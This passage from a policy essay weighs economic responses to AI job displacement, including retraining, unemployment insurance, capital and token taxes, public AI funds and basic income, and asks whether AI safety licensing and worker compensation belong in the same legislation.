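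This is good evidence for Anthropic's preference for employer-linked training, but these programmes were small and screened applicants for basic skills and motivation. Most participants had been on low wages, unlike a displaced marketing manager. The programmes also depended on staff who knew which jobs were worth training for, and AI makes that much harder to predict. The WorkAdvance provider with the largest gains prepared people for jobs in information technology, which AI may now threaten.

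Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that past results on retraining may not apply to displacement by AI. It suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected programmes to see whether they still worked on a large scale. The test would be useful because a programme that places 200 carefully chosen people with local employers may fail with 20,000.

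The evidence is weaker for retention credits, which pay companies to keep workers. Italy's subsidies for companies that cut workers' hours instead of dismissing them saved jobs during the Great Recession. But the subsidies kept people at unproductive companies, and the jobs often did not last. Governments must also work out which workers companies would have kept without the credit. The United States paid a similar credit during the pandemic, and it attracted widespread fraud.

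### Longer unemployment benefits

Most American states normally pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. During the Great Recession, the federal government and the states extended this to as many as 99 weeks. Economists could not simply compare states with long and short benefits, because the extensions went to states with high unemployment.

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and two colleagues used errors in unemployment data to estimate the effect of extending unemployment benefits. Governments based the extensions on early estimates of unemployment, which statisticians later revised, so some states got longer benefits because of an error. By comparing those states with others that had similar true unemployment, the researchers estimated that the extensions raised the national rate, which peaked at 10 percent, by at most 0.3 percentage points. Other economists compared neighbouring counties across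 state borders and found a much larger effect, but their method is more vulnerable to differences between the states' economies.

The pandemic provided more evidence about larger unemployment benefits than about longer ones. The federal government added $600 a week in 2020 and later $300, and the first supplement raised many people's benefits above their old wages. Peter Ganong and colleagues used bank records to compare people whose income the supplements raised by different amounts. The supplements substantially increased spending but only slightly reduced the rate at which people found jobs.

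Ending benefits harms households. In an earlier study of bank records, Ganong and Pascal Noel found that households cut spending on everyday goods and services by about 12 percent when their benefits ran out, even though the cutoff was predictable. This finding supports both longer benefits and the basic needs payments that would follow them.

The evidence for longer unemployment insurance is strong for recessions, when there are too few jobs and most people will eventually return to similar work. It's weaker for people whose occupation is disappearing. A laid-off translator could spend a year of benefits looking for translation jobs that no longer exist, which may delay a necessary change of career. Combining the benefits with counselling and wage insurance would reduce this risk by helping the translator choose another occupation and replacing part of the lost income if the new job pays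 less.

### Is unemployment the right trigger?

The unemployment rate has practical advantages. The government publishes it every month, most people understand it, and a company or politician cannot easily manipulate it. The summary that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay calls high unemployment the "single strongest signal" that much of society is missing out on the gains from AI.

But the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have recently looked for it, or are on temporary layoff. In November there were 6.9 million unemployed people in a labour force of about 172 million. If two million of them stopped looking, the rate would fall from 4.0 to about 2.9 percent without anyone finding a job. The rate also misses workers who take new jobs at much lower pay. The marketing manager would no longer count as unemployed from the first day of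 the new job, which is also when wage insurance would begin to help.

A national unemployment rate can also hide severe losses in a few occupations. Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and labour force participation may be better measures, because employers may stop recruiting long before they lay anyone off. The study of young workers fits this concern, since their employment gap widened while the national rate stayed low. Anthropic recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but does not say what levels would trigger more help.

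Hiring would also be an unreliable trigger by itself, because it falls when interest rates rise. Labor force participation has a similar problem, because it falls as the population ages. A formula that combined several measures might be more accurate, but it would be harder for the public to understand, and Congress would probably argue over how to weight them.

Different kinds of help work best with different triggers. The unemployment rate is a sensible trigger for extending unemployment insurance, because it reflects how hard it is to find work generally. Counselling and retraining could start when employment falls in a particular occupation or industry. Wage insurance needs no national trigger, since spending on it rises automatically as more people take worse-paid jobs. But this only works if the programme already exists, which is a good reason to set it up while unemployment is low.

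### Should workers displaced by AI get more?

An insurance company might replace one worker with an AI system and, in the same month, dismiss another in a similar job because sales have fallen. The two would have the same rent to pay and might compete for the same vacancies, so it is hard to see why the first should receive more support.

One argument for special treatment is that AI may greatly benefit society as a whole while a small group bears the losses. Compensating that group would be fair and might reduce opposition to the technology. Congress accepted the same argument about trade when it created the trade programme. Workers displaced by AI may also face worse prospects than other people who lose their jobs, because AI can make their skills less valuable everywhere at once. Goldman found that people displaced by AI were taking about five weeks longer to find work, and that those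 aged 35 and over were hit hardest (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

Greater need is a good reason for more help, but the government can measure need directly. It can see how long someone has been out of work, how much less their new job pays and whether their old occupation is shrinking. To decide whether AI caused a layoff, officials would need to know what the company would have done without AI. The trade programme required an investigation of each group of workers who applied, even though imports leave a much clearer record than software does. Companies would also have reasons to lie. If their taxes rose with the number of jobs they automated, they would blame falling sales, and if the benefits cost them nothing, they might blame AI to make a layoff look more generous.

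A special programme for workers displaced by AI would also miss young people whom employers never hired, since they have no layoff to attribute to AI. The government should therefore give the same help to everyone with the same loss, whatever caused it. AI companies could still pay a larger share of the cost through a tax, which would not require proof of which workers their models replaced.

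## Proposals to share the ownership and income of AI capital

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If AI takes over much of the work people are now paid to do, the government could lose revenue just as more displaced workers need support. Most people also own very little of the capital that would be earning the money instead.

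National income goes partly to workers, as wages and benefits, and partly to the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $5,000. The company keeps the $55,000 difference unless competition forces it to cut its prices. If the clerk finds equally good work elsewhere, labour's share of national income may barely change. If AI can also do most other jobs, income shifts permanently from workers to shareholders.

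### Why public revenue would suffer

Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. If labour receives 60 percent of national income and capital the rest, the government collects 18 percent of national income from labour and 6 percent from capital, or 24 percent in all. If labour's share falls to 50 percent, the government collects 15 percent and 7.5 percent, or 22.5 percent in all. The economy would have to grow by about 6.7 percent to raise the same revenue.

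*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models an economy in which AI adds a percentage point to annual productivity growth and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. It assumes this income is taxed at 15 percent, after allowing for deferred gains and evasion. After thirty years, output is 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and federal debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP. If labour had shared in the extra income, debt would have been lower by 94 percent of GDP. The shift to capital therefore roughly halves the fiscal gain from AI. The estimate excludes spending on any new programmes for people without work.

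A more extreme shift would be harder to manage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could ever collect from wages, as a share of output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how much people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. With an illustrative *ε* of 0.5, the limit is about 46 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income. When capital receives 90 percent, the limit is 9.5 percent, and the government would have to tax wages at 95 percent to reach it.

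ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) calls this concern overstated. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share fell dramatically for many years, which is unlikely because displaced workers rarely leave the labour market for good. American employment so far supports ITIF's view. Korinek and Lockwood don't treat a collapse in labour income as certain either, but they want governments to prepare for it.

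### Higher taxes on capital

The simplest remedy is to tax capital more. In the example, raising the tax rate on capital from 15 to 18 percent would bring revenue back to 24 percent of income.

OpenAI made similar suggestions in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI warned that AI could erode the tax base that funds Social Security and Medicaid, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). Its options included higher taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the rich and on "sustained AI-driven returns", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei has also suggested raising the capital gains tax or taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income. His company, Anthropic, lists such taxes as possible responses to mass unemployment but says it is not yet ready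 to advocate any of them.

Some of the extra revenue could come from closing gaps in existing taxes. For example, if an American holds shares until death, nobody pays income tax on the gains up to then, because the heirs owe tax only on later gains. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal to end this rule and raise the corporate tax rate. They warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and that capital can move abroad.

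Korinek and Lockwood distinguish normal returns from rents, which are profits beyond what an investor needed to go ahead. If investors will build a data centre for an 8 percent return and it earns 8 percent, a tax may stop them from building the next one. If it earns 30 percent, the government can take much of the excess without changing their decision. But a very profitable AI company may be one of ten risky bets, nine of which failed, and investors will not fund all ten if the government treats the winner's whole profit as a windfall.

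They would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax at a constant rate taxes wages and existing wealth when people spend them, but does not reduce the reward for saving. As Anthropic noted in 2025, 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a value-added tax. The United States is the exception. Such taxes fall hardest on poorer people, who spend most of what they earn, unless the government returns some of the money to them.

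### Levies on AI use

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model processes. A token tax would add a fee to that charge. A compute tax would instead apply to the chips and data centres that run the models.

Critics object that such taxes would discourage useful adoption. A hospital would pay extra if it used a model to read scans, but not if it kept its slower methods. Korinek and Lockwood agree about business use. They would tax tokens sold to consumers, exempt those that businesses use in production, and leave compute alone for now, since taxing it would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They would tax compute heavily only if autonomous AI systems came to own and reinvest most of the economy's wealth, so that little of it reached humans who could be taxed. Using a simple model, they calculate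 that the best annual tax on the systems' capital would then be about 4 percent.

A token tax that exempted businesses would raise little. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who connect their own software to its models, not from subscriptions, according to an estimate in Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, and many of those customers are businesses. A value-added tax handles this better because it eventually taxes the value AI creates inside a business through the price of what the business sells.

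There is also a case for discouraging some adoption. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that when compensating displaced workers is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can push companies towards tools that make workers more productive. A token tax would not do this well, because an employer would pay the same whether the tokens helped a nurse or replaced one.

### Capital accounts and equity for workers

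Taxes let the government take part of the income from capital each year. Other proposals would give people the capital itself.

The government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them, first to young adults and workers in the most exposed occupations, and eventually to every working-age adult. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move for a job. Shares in AI companies could supply some of the funding. Windfall Trust points out that Anthropic has not promised any of its own shares, and says that giving some to the public when it lists on the stock market would be a good test of its sincerity.

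Accounts take years to become useful because most of their eventual value comes from compound growth. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,145 in two years and $3,380 in eighteen. Such an account could help a child born this year pay for a course in 2044, but it would barely help someone who loses a job in 2028. The government would have to deposit almost $17,500 now for an account to be worth $20,000 in two years. Doing this for all working-age adults would cost about $3.7 trillion and amount to a large cash payment with a short delay.

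The rules on withdrawal also matter. Dynan and colleagues explain that a person could hold shares in an index fund and sell them at will, or hold only a claim on a government fund that pays out in old age. People may sell early or invest badly if they have full control, but may not feel that they own anything if they have none.

Anthropic also mentions giving workers partial ownership of AI companies but does not say which workers. If it means the companies' own employees, the shares would go to some of the people who need them least. A scheme for displaced workers would have to include people who never worked for an AI company, so it would differ little from a capital account.

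### A public fund that owns AI shares

A sovereign wealth fund holds the shares collectively. OpenAI proposed a nationally managed fund, seeded partly by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). It would cover every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

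Bernie Sanders introduced a much more forceful version in the Senate on 18 June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In a survey reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 69 percent of respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund.

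Sanders's office says a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone more than $1,000 at first. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but fast-growing technology companies often pay no dividends. Without dividends, the fund would have to sell about 5 percent of its shares each year to make the payments, and half of them would be gone in fourteen years. The office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would owe nobody money, but a fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any fall in its value.

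The tax would apply to any company that later reached $200 million in annual AI sales, Newsday reported. Start-ups would therefore face a permanent rule that they must give up half the company if they reach that threshold. Korinek and Lockwood note that a surprise levy on existing wealth does little economic damage in theory, but investors who have seen one will expect another. The two prefer funds that buy shares with tax revenue.

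Buying shares is fairer to existing owners, but it costs the public a lot, and a fund that buys on the stock market cannot acquire stakes in privately held firms. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that these firms own 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. They suggest beginning with modest purchases, or passing a law that would start purchases automatically if capital's share of income rose past a set level.

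Owning shares has some advantages over taxing profits. Companies work hard to reduce their taxes, mostly to have more to give shareholders, so a public shareholder would benefit from the same efforts. Dynan and colleagues also think that ownership would survive changes of government better than a tax rate, which a narrow majority can cut.

### Universal basic income, and the evidence from Alaska

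A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for each American would cost more than $5 trillion, which is nearly as much as all federal spending other than defence and interest, and about a sixth of national output. The government in the tax example would have to raise the tax rate on capital from 15 percent to almost 50 to pay for it from capital alone. Replacing existing benefits would cover some of the cost, but it would move money from poor households, which now get most of the help, to middle-income ones.

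Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a state-owned fund. The state's constitution puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into this fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. In recent decades the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states that had similar labour markets before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent. Some people probably worked less, while local spending of the dividend created jobs for others.

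Trials have tested larger payments on fewer people. In Texas and Illinois, Eva Vivalt and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Sam Altman helped fund the study. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their income apart from the payments was roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, so most of the payment still added to their total income. In Finland, the government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years and let them keep the money if they found work. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, though a change in unemployment benefit rules makes that result hard to interpret.

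These studies are good evidence that moderate payments do not make most people stop working, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a UBI large enough to live on. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal but far too small for that, and the payments in the trials were temporary, so quitting a job would have been risky. None of the recipients paid the higher taxes that a national scheme would need. If AI left the economy permanently short of jobs, a fall in working hours would matter less. A bigger worry then would be that many people want work as well as money. In a survey cited by Dynan and colleagues, 39 percent of Americans preferred a guaranteed public job if AI did almost all paid work, and 31 percent preferred a universal payment.

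Alaska's public fund holds more than $100,000 per resident, five times what Sanders's would hold per American, yet pays only a modest dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. The state constitution protected the fund's capital but not the dividend. Ownership may therefore be harder to reverse than a tax, as Dynan and colleagues expect, without guaranteeing anyone an income.

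| Instrument | How soon it could help | Public cost | Who bears the tax | Who controls the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital accounts | Decades, unless the first deposit is large | Low with small deposits | Taxpayers, or AI shareholders if companies give shares | Individuals, within set limits |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Years if it buys shares gradually; sooner if it takes them | The purchase price, or nothing up front if it takes shares | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | A government body or independent board |
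| Equity for workers | When the shares pay dividends or workers can sell them | Low, unless the government subsidises it | Existing shareholders | Workers |
| Levies on AI use | Soon after a law takes effect | Raises money, but may slow adoption | AI users, and partly AI companies | No change |
| Higher capital taxes | Soon after a law takes effect | Raises money, but may reduce investment | Shareholders, and partly workers if investment falls | No change |
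| Universal basic income | Within months, once a payment system exists | Over $5 trillion a year at $15,000 each | Depends on the tax that funds it | No change |

### Countries without AI companies

Most of these plans assume that governments can tax the companies that profit from AI. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that profits may become concentrated in a few highly automated multinationals, reducing corporate tax revenue outside the leading AI countries. A country such as Kenya could then lose call-centre jobs to a company that owes it almost no tax.

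Taxing sales would help, because a government can tax AI services where customers use them. The legal scholar David Gamage, whose ideas Anthropic summarised in 2025, also proposes dividing a company's taxable profit among governments according to where its customers are. But smaller countries may not be free to adopt such taxes. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Any government can instead buy shares in listed AI companies, as Norway's fund has long done with American technology companies. However, the countries most at risk often have the least money to invest.

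### A government that owns what it regulates

A state that owns shares in AI companies profits when they do, and strict regulation may reduce those profits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that Sanders's plan would give the government incentives to make sure the companies never fail. Under that plan, an order that delayed the best models and lowered AI share prices by 5 percent would cost the public fund $350 billion, as much as a year's dividend. Voters expecting dividend cheques would know this, as would the president who appoints the officials deciding on the order.

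Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking, among other things, insurance against regulation.

Sanders sees public ownership as a way to restrain AI companies. He wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and his proposed commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. Wilkins and Tucker likewise argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. A determined commission could stop a dangerous release from inside the company, but it would also be responsible for the dividend, and its members would face pressure to protect it.

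A government that taxes profits already gains when companies prosper, but a large stake in a few AI companies makes this conflict of interest much stronger. Norway's and Alaska's funds, which Sanders cites as models, reduce the problem by investing widely. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it owns no shares in the companies that Norway regulates most closely. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, adds that AI companies differ greatly from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Oil stays in the ground until somebody extracts it, whereas engineers and new investment can leave.

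A fund that held small, non-voting stakes in thousands of companies would lose little if the government blocked one model. It would also collect some of the profits of ordinary businesses that use AI, which may exceed the profits of the businesses that build it. Dynan and colleagues caution that a later government might remove such limits on the fund's holdings. A diversified fund would give the public no say over what AI companies release, but the government can get that power by statute without owning shares.

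## Why safety powers and economic compensation are argued together

Dario Amodei and Bernie Sanders both want the government to have the power to stop AI models and to protect people's livelihoods. They agree that the problems of dangerous models and displaced workers are connected, but they want very different policies. Congress could also let officials block dangerous models without helping displaced workers, or do the reverse.

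### Two versions of the connection

Anthropic released its safety and economic frameworks together in June 2026. The summary published with Amodei's essay describes them as "two sides of the same challenge". Amodei thinks the safety and economic problems both come from how quickly AI is advancing. AI that can do most intellectual work may soon help people make weapons and replace workers faster than they can find other jobs. In the essay, he calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" but thinks it may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

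Even so, he would let officials block a model only over the four risks in Anthropic's safety framework, and would use separate programmes to help workers.

Sanders puts more of the blame on the people who own the technology. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he argues that the "AI oligarchs" want to replace workers in general, not just automate specific jobs. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders asked at a press conference with union leaders how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. If the owners are the problem, compensating workers afterwards is not enough, because the same few executives would still decide how fast AI advances and what it is for.

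Sanders joins the two issues most directly in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress required the government to review and approve AI products before release, and adopted policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share AI companies' wealth with the public. Further conditions cover electricity bills, the environment, local consent and union jobs.

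Officials would have to ensure that a product did not threaten "the health and well-being of working families", so they could apparently refuse one because of its effect on jobs. Amodei's plan would forbid them to consider that effect.

The moratorium would give AI companies a reason to support aid for workers, because a safety law alone would not let them resume building data centres. But no law could prevent all displacement, so Congress would have to decide how much protection was enough to lift the moratorium. Existing data centres could also keep running in the meantime, and employers could continue replacing workers with the models they already had.

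Danger and job displacement come from the same progress in AI, but often from different models, which weakens the argument from a common cause. Mythos Preview alarmed governments while only selected organisations could use it, whereas a cheap, safe model that processes insurance claims could eliminate thousands of jobs. Anthropic designed its economic proposals for the spread of abilities that AI already has or will gain within about a year. Because employers can use existing models, much of the job displacement could happen even if no company released another frontier model. Governments can also regulate two harms from the same source separately. The United States, for example, assigns car crash safety and exhaust emissions to different agencies under different laws.

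### Would sharing the gains win consent?

Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxiety, which will keep surfacing this way unless politicians address it directly. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that 70 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed AI data centres in their area, and that in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. She also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

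These figures do not show that compensation would change anyone's mind. Some people oppose a data centre because of the noise or their electricity bills, and a dividend is unlikely to reassure someone who fears extinction. The best version of the consent argument is that people have different fears, so a government that wants broad support has to address both the safety and the economic ones.

Compensation is possible in principle. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises some workers' wages and cuts the wages of workers it can replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer's income rises from $100,000 to $150,000 while a translator's falls from $60,000 to $40,000. If the government moves $25,000 from the lawyer to the translator, the lawyer ends up with $125,000 and the translator with $65,000, both more than they had before AI. The model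 assumes that taxes don't change how much people work. Real taxes would reduce the gain, and the translator benefits only if the government makes the transfer.

### The trade bargain of 1962

The United States has made this kind of promise before. In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress for authority to cut many tariffs by up to half. Cheaper imports would benefit most Americans, but some would lose their jobs, and Kennedy said those people should not have to bear "the full brunt of the impact". Congress gave him the authority and created Trade Adjustment Assistance in the same law. Displaced workers could receive 65 percent of their former wages, within limits, usually for up to a year, along with retraining and help with moving. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, supported the bargain.

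For seven years the programme paid no worker anything. To qualify, workers had to show that a tariff cut was the main cause of increased imports and that those imports were the main cause of their layoff. Officials approved the first group of workers in November 1969. By the early 1970s union leaders were calling the assistance "burial insurance", and the AFL-CIO had turned against freer trade.

Congress loosened the rules in 1974. Spending jumped to about $1.6 billion in 1980, much of it for laid-off car workers, and Congress cut the benefits the next year. The programme stayed small compared with the damage. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that, in areas exposed to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as trade assistance.

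The pairing also let each party use the assistance as a bargaining chip. In June 2015, House Democrats helped vote it down, although most of them liked it, because under the voting rules its defeat would also block new authority for trade deals. Republican leaders then passed the trade authority separately, and the assistance followed in another bill. When the programme came up for renewal again, Republicans wanted to pair it with new trade authority, which President Biden had not requested. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, while the trade agreements stayed in force.

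Compensation in a bargain over AI should therefore start when the disruption starts, without requiring workers to prove its cause, and last at least as long as the policy it accompanies. The comparison with tariffs is inexact because the government chose to cut tariffs, while companies release AI models on their own. A licensing law would make the cases more alike, because officials would approve each release, and people who lost their jobs could reasonably say that the government had allowed it.

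### Slowing deployment to protect jobs

A government could slow rapid displacement instead of compensating workers for it. Anthropic says it would support "regulations and incentives at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement" if disruption reached the level it associates with 10 percent unemployment. It wants the rules to apply to every company, since one that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors. But it does not specify the rules. The government might tax employers that automate quickly, require long notice before layoffs, or limit what AI companies may sell, and these would have very different effects.

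Slowing AI deployment could reduce the number of people out of work at once. Suppose AI displaces ten million American workers, and each takes eight months to find another job. If this happens evenly over two years, about 3.3 million of them are out of work at any time, which adds about 1.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Over five years, the figures are 1.3 million and 0.8 points. The total time people spend out of work is the same, unless they find jobs faster when fewer others are looking. If there are no other jobs to find, slowing deployment only delays unemployment.

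Anthropic bases its position on Korinek and Stiglitz's work on steering technology, where steering mostly means changing technology's direction rather than its speed. In INET's *Steering AI to enhance jobs and prepare for future transformation*, Korinek says he strongly believes in technological progress but wants it to move in the right direction. That argument supports slowing the automation of some jobs much more than it supports delaying every new model.

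*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) argues that steering technology has greater benefits where social safety nets are less efficient. Steering and compensation are therefore partly substitutes, so a country that supports displaced workers well has less reason to hold the technology back. As AI makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering grow up to a threshold and then decline, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Anthropic's plan follows roughly this order, proposing to slow displacement during a severe recession and provide lasting income support if things get worse.

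Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo, whom Anthropic cites in support of its retention credits, make a more direct economic case for slowing down. They found that temporary taxes on a new technology can improve welfare when workers need time to adjust.

Unemployment of 10 percent is a poor trigger, though. The rate reached 10 percent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and restricting useful software in such a recession would probably make it worse. If AI did push unemployment that high, employers would already have adopted much of it by then. A tax that rose gradually as an industry automated could begin earlier and would be less likely to be triggered by a recession that AI didn't cause.

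### Attaching conditions to a licence

A company that needs permission to sell its main product will give up a good deal to get it, so a government that licensed AI models could demand a fee, shares in the company or a promise to retrain workers. Some politicians in both major US parties are interested in public ownership. Vice President Vance has said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

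The US government has already used a national security review to protect jobs. In June 2025, President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto some plant closures and transfers of jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary objected.

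Some conditions are easy to defend, such as requiring AI developers to pay for their evaluations. Drug companies already pay the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, and the money helps fund its reviewers. A condition unrelated to the reason for the licence is harder to defend. When a government demands a concession from a landowner in return for a building permit, the Supreme Court requires the concession to be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportionate to it. Courts might not extend that rule to AI, but a demand for 5 percent of a company in return for approving a safe model would clearly fail it.

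Licence conditions would also reach the wrong companies. They would bind the few developers of frontier models, but not an insurer that replaces its clerks with an older model. And if the government took shares as a condition of the licence, it would have a conflict of interest as part-owner of the companies it regulates.

Congress can tax AI companies and the employers that use their models without this leverage. The leverage would be much more useful to an administration that cannot get such a tax through Congress. Voters should be especially wary of it then, because officials would be raising money that Congress had declined to raise.

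### The case for separate laws

A power limited to catastrophic risk could not lawfully be used to save jobs. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. If an accounting model passed every safety test but seemed likely to eliminate 500,000 jobs, a Commerce Secretary who used this power to block it would probably lose in court. Congress could let officials block models over job losses as well, but almost every useful model threatens somebody's job, so officials could then find a reason to block nearly any model. That would undo the best protection against abuse, which is the limit to catastrophic risk.

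The two policies also differ in how they would work from day to day.

| | Blocking dangerous models | Supporting displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Model tests, incidents, safeguards | Employment, wages, hiring, benefit claims |
| Suitable agencies | Commerce Department and its testing centre | Labor Department, state unemployment offices, Treasury |
| Time to act | Days or weeks | Months to set up, then years of payments |
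| When the measure ends | The developer fixes the fault | The worker finds a job, or never if demand for labour stays low |

Congress is mostly treating safety powers and economic compensation as separate subjects. Hashim and colleagues compare the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, and list no compensation for displaced workers and no public ownership. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would compensate people harmed by a model's unintended actions, but not workers replaced by the model. Congressman Ted Lieu's office describes the Lieu–Moran bill as being about the ability to shut systems down.

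Even the proposed ban on superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes no help for workers. When they announced the ban, they argued for it mainly on the grounds of loss of control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). When Sanders called for the ban in a Senate speech in early December, he also warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

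The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September did not ask for compensation either. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), mentions whistleblower protections and children's chatbots as other matters deserving attention. It does not mention displaced workers, although one signatory, Economic Security Project Action, belongs to a group best known for promoting guaranteed income.

Combining safety powers and economic compensation in one bill can lose votes. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, covered the workforce, education and research as well as catastrophic risk, and industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). It offered workers little, mainly a requirement to disclose AI-related mass layoffs, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among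 its provisions. Its sponsors soon introduced a bill containing only the rules for frontier developers, which suggests they thought a narrower bill had a better chance. However, that bill has not passed either, and much of the opposition to the draft was about state laws.

Senate procedure also favours separate bills. The ban on superintelligence has sat in the Commerce Committee since September, and Sanders is due to lead the committee responsible for labour in January, Gioino reports. The Senate can sometimes pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A licensing system would probably not qualify, because the procedure excludes rules whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. If Democrats put both policies into one ordinary bill, they would need 60 votes for the worker payments as well.

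Politicians can campaign for safety powers and economic compensation together even if they put them in separate bills. In July, Senator Mark Warner announced a package of several bills that included safety testing before release and a fund for workers changing jobs, according to The Framework Podcast (2026). Separate bills allow one part to pass if another stalls, but Congress may pass only the part that companies like.

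Companies might even encourage this by promising generous compensation later in exchange for favourable rules now. By October, Anthropic had a detailed draft bill on blocking models that would also have overridden some state laws. Its June plans for responding to mass unemployment were much vaguer and did not commit it to any particular tax or payment. Uncertainty about the economy partly explains the difference, and Amodei has promised financial backing for both frameworks. But Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share", and it could now support a specific tax that would take effect only if labour's share of national income fell below a set level.
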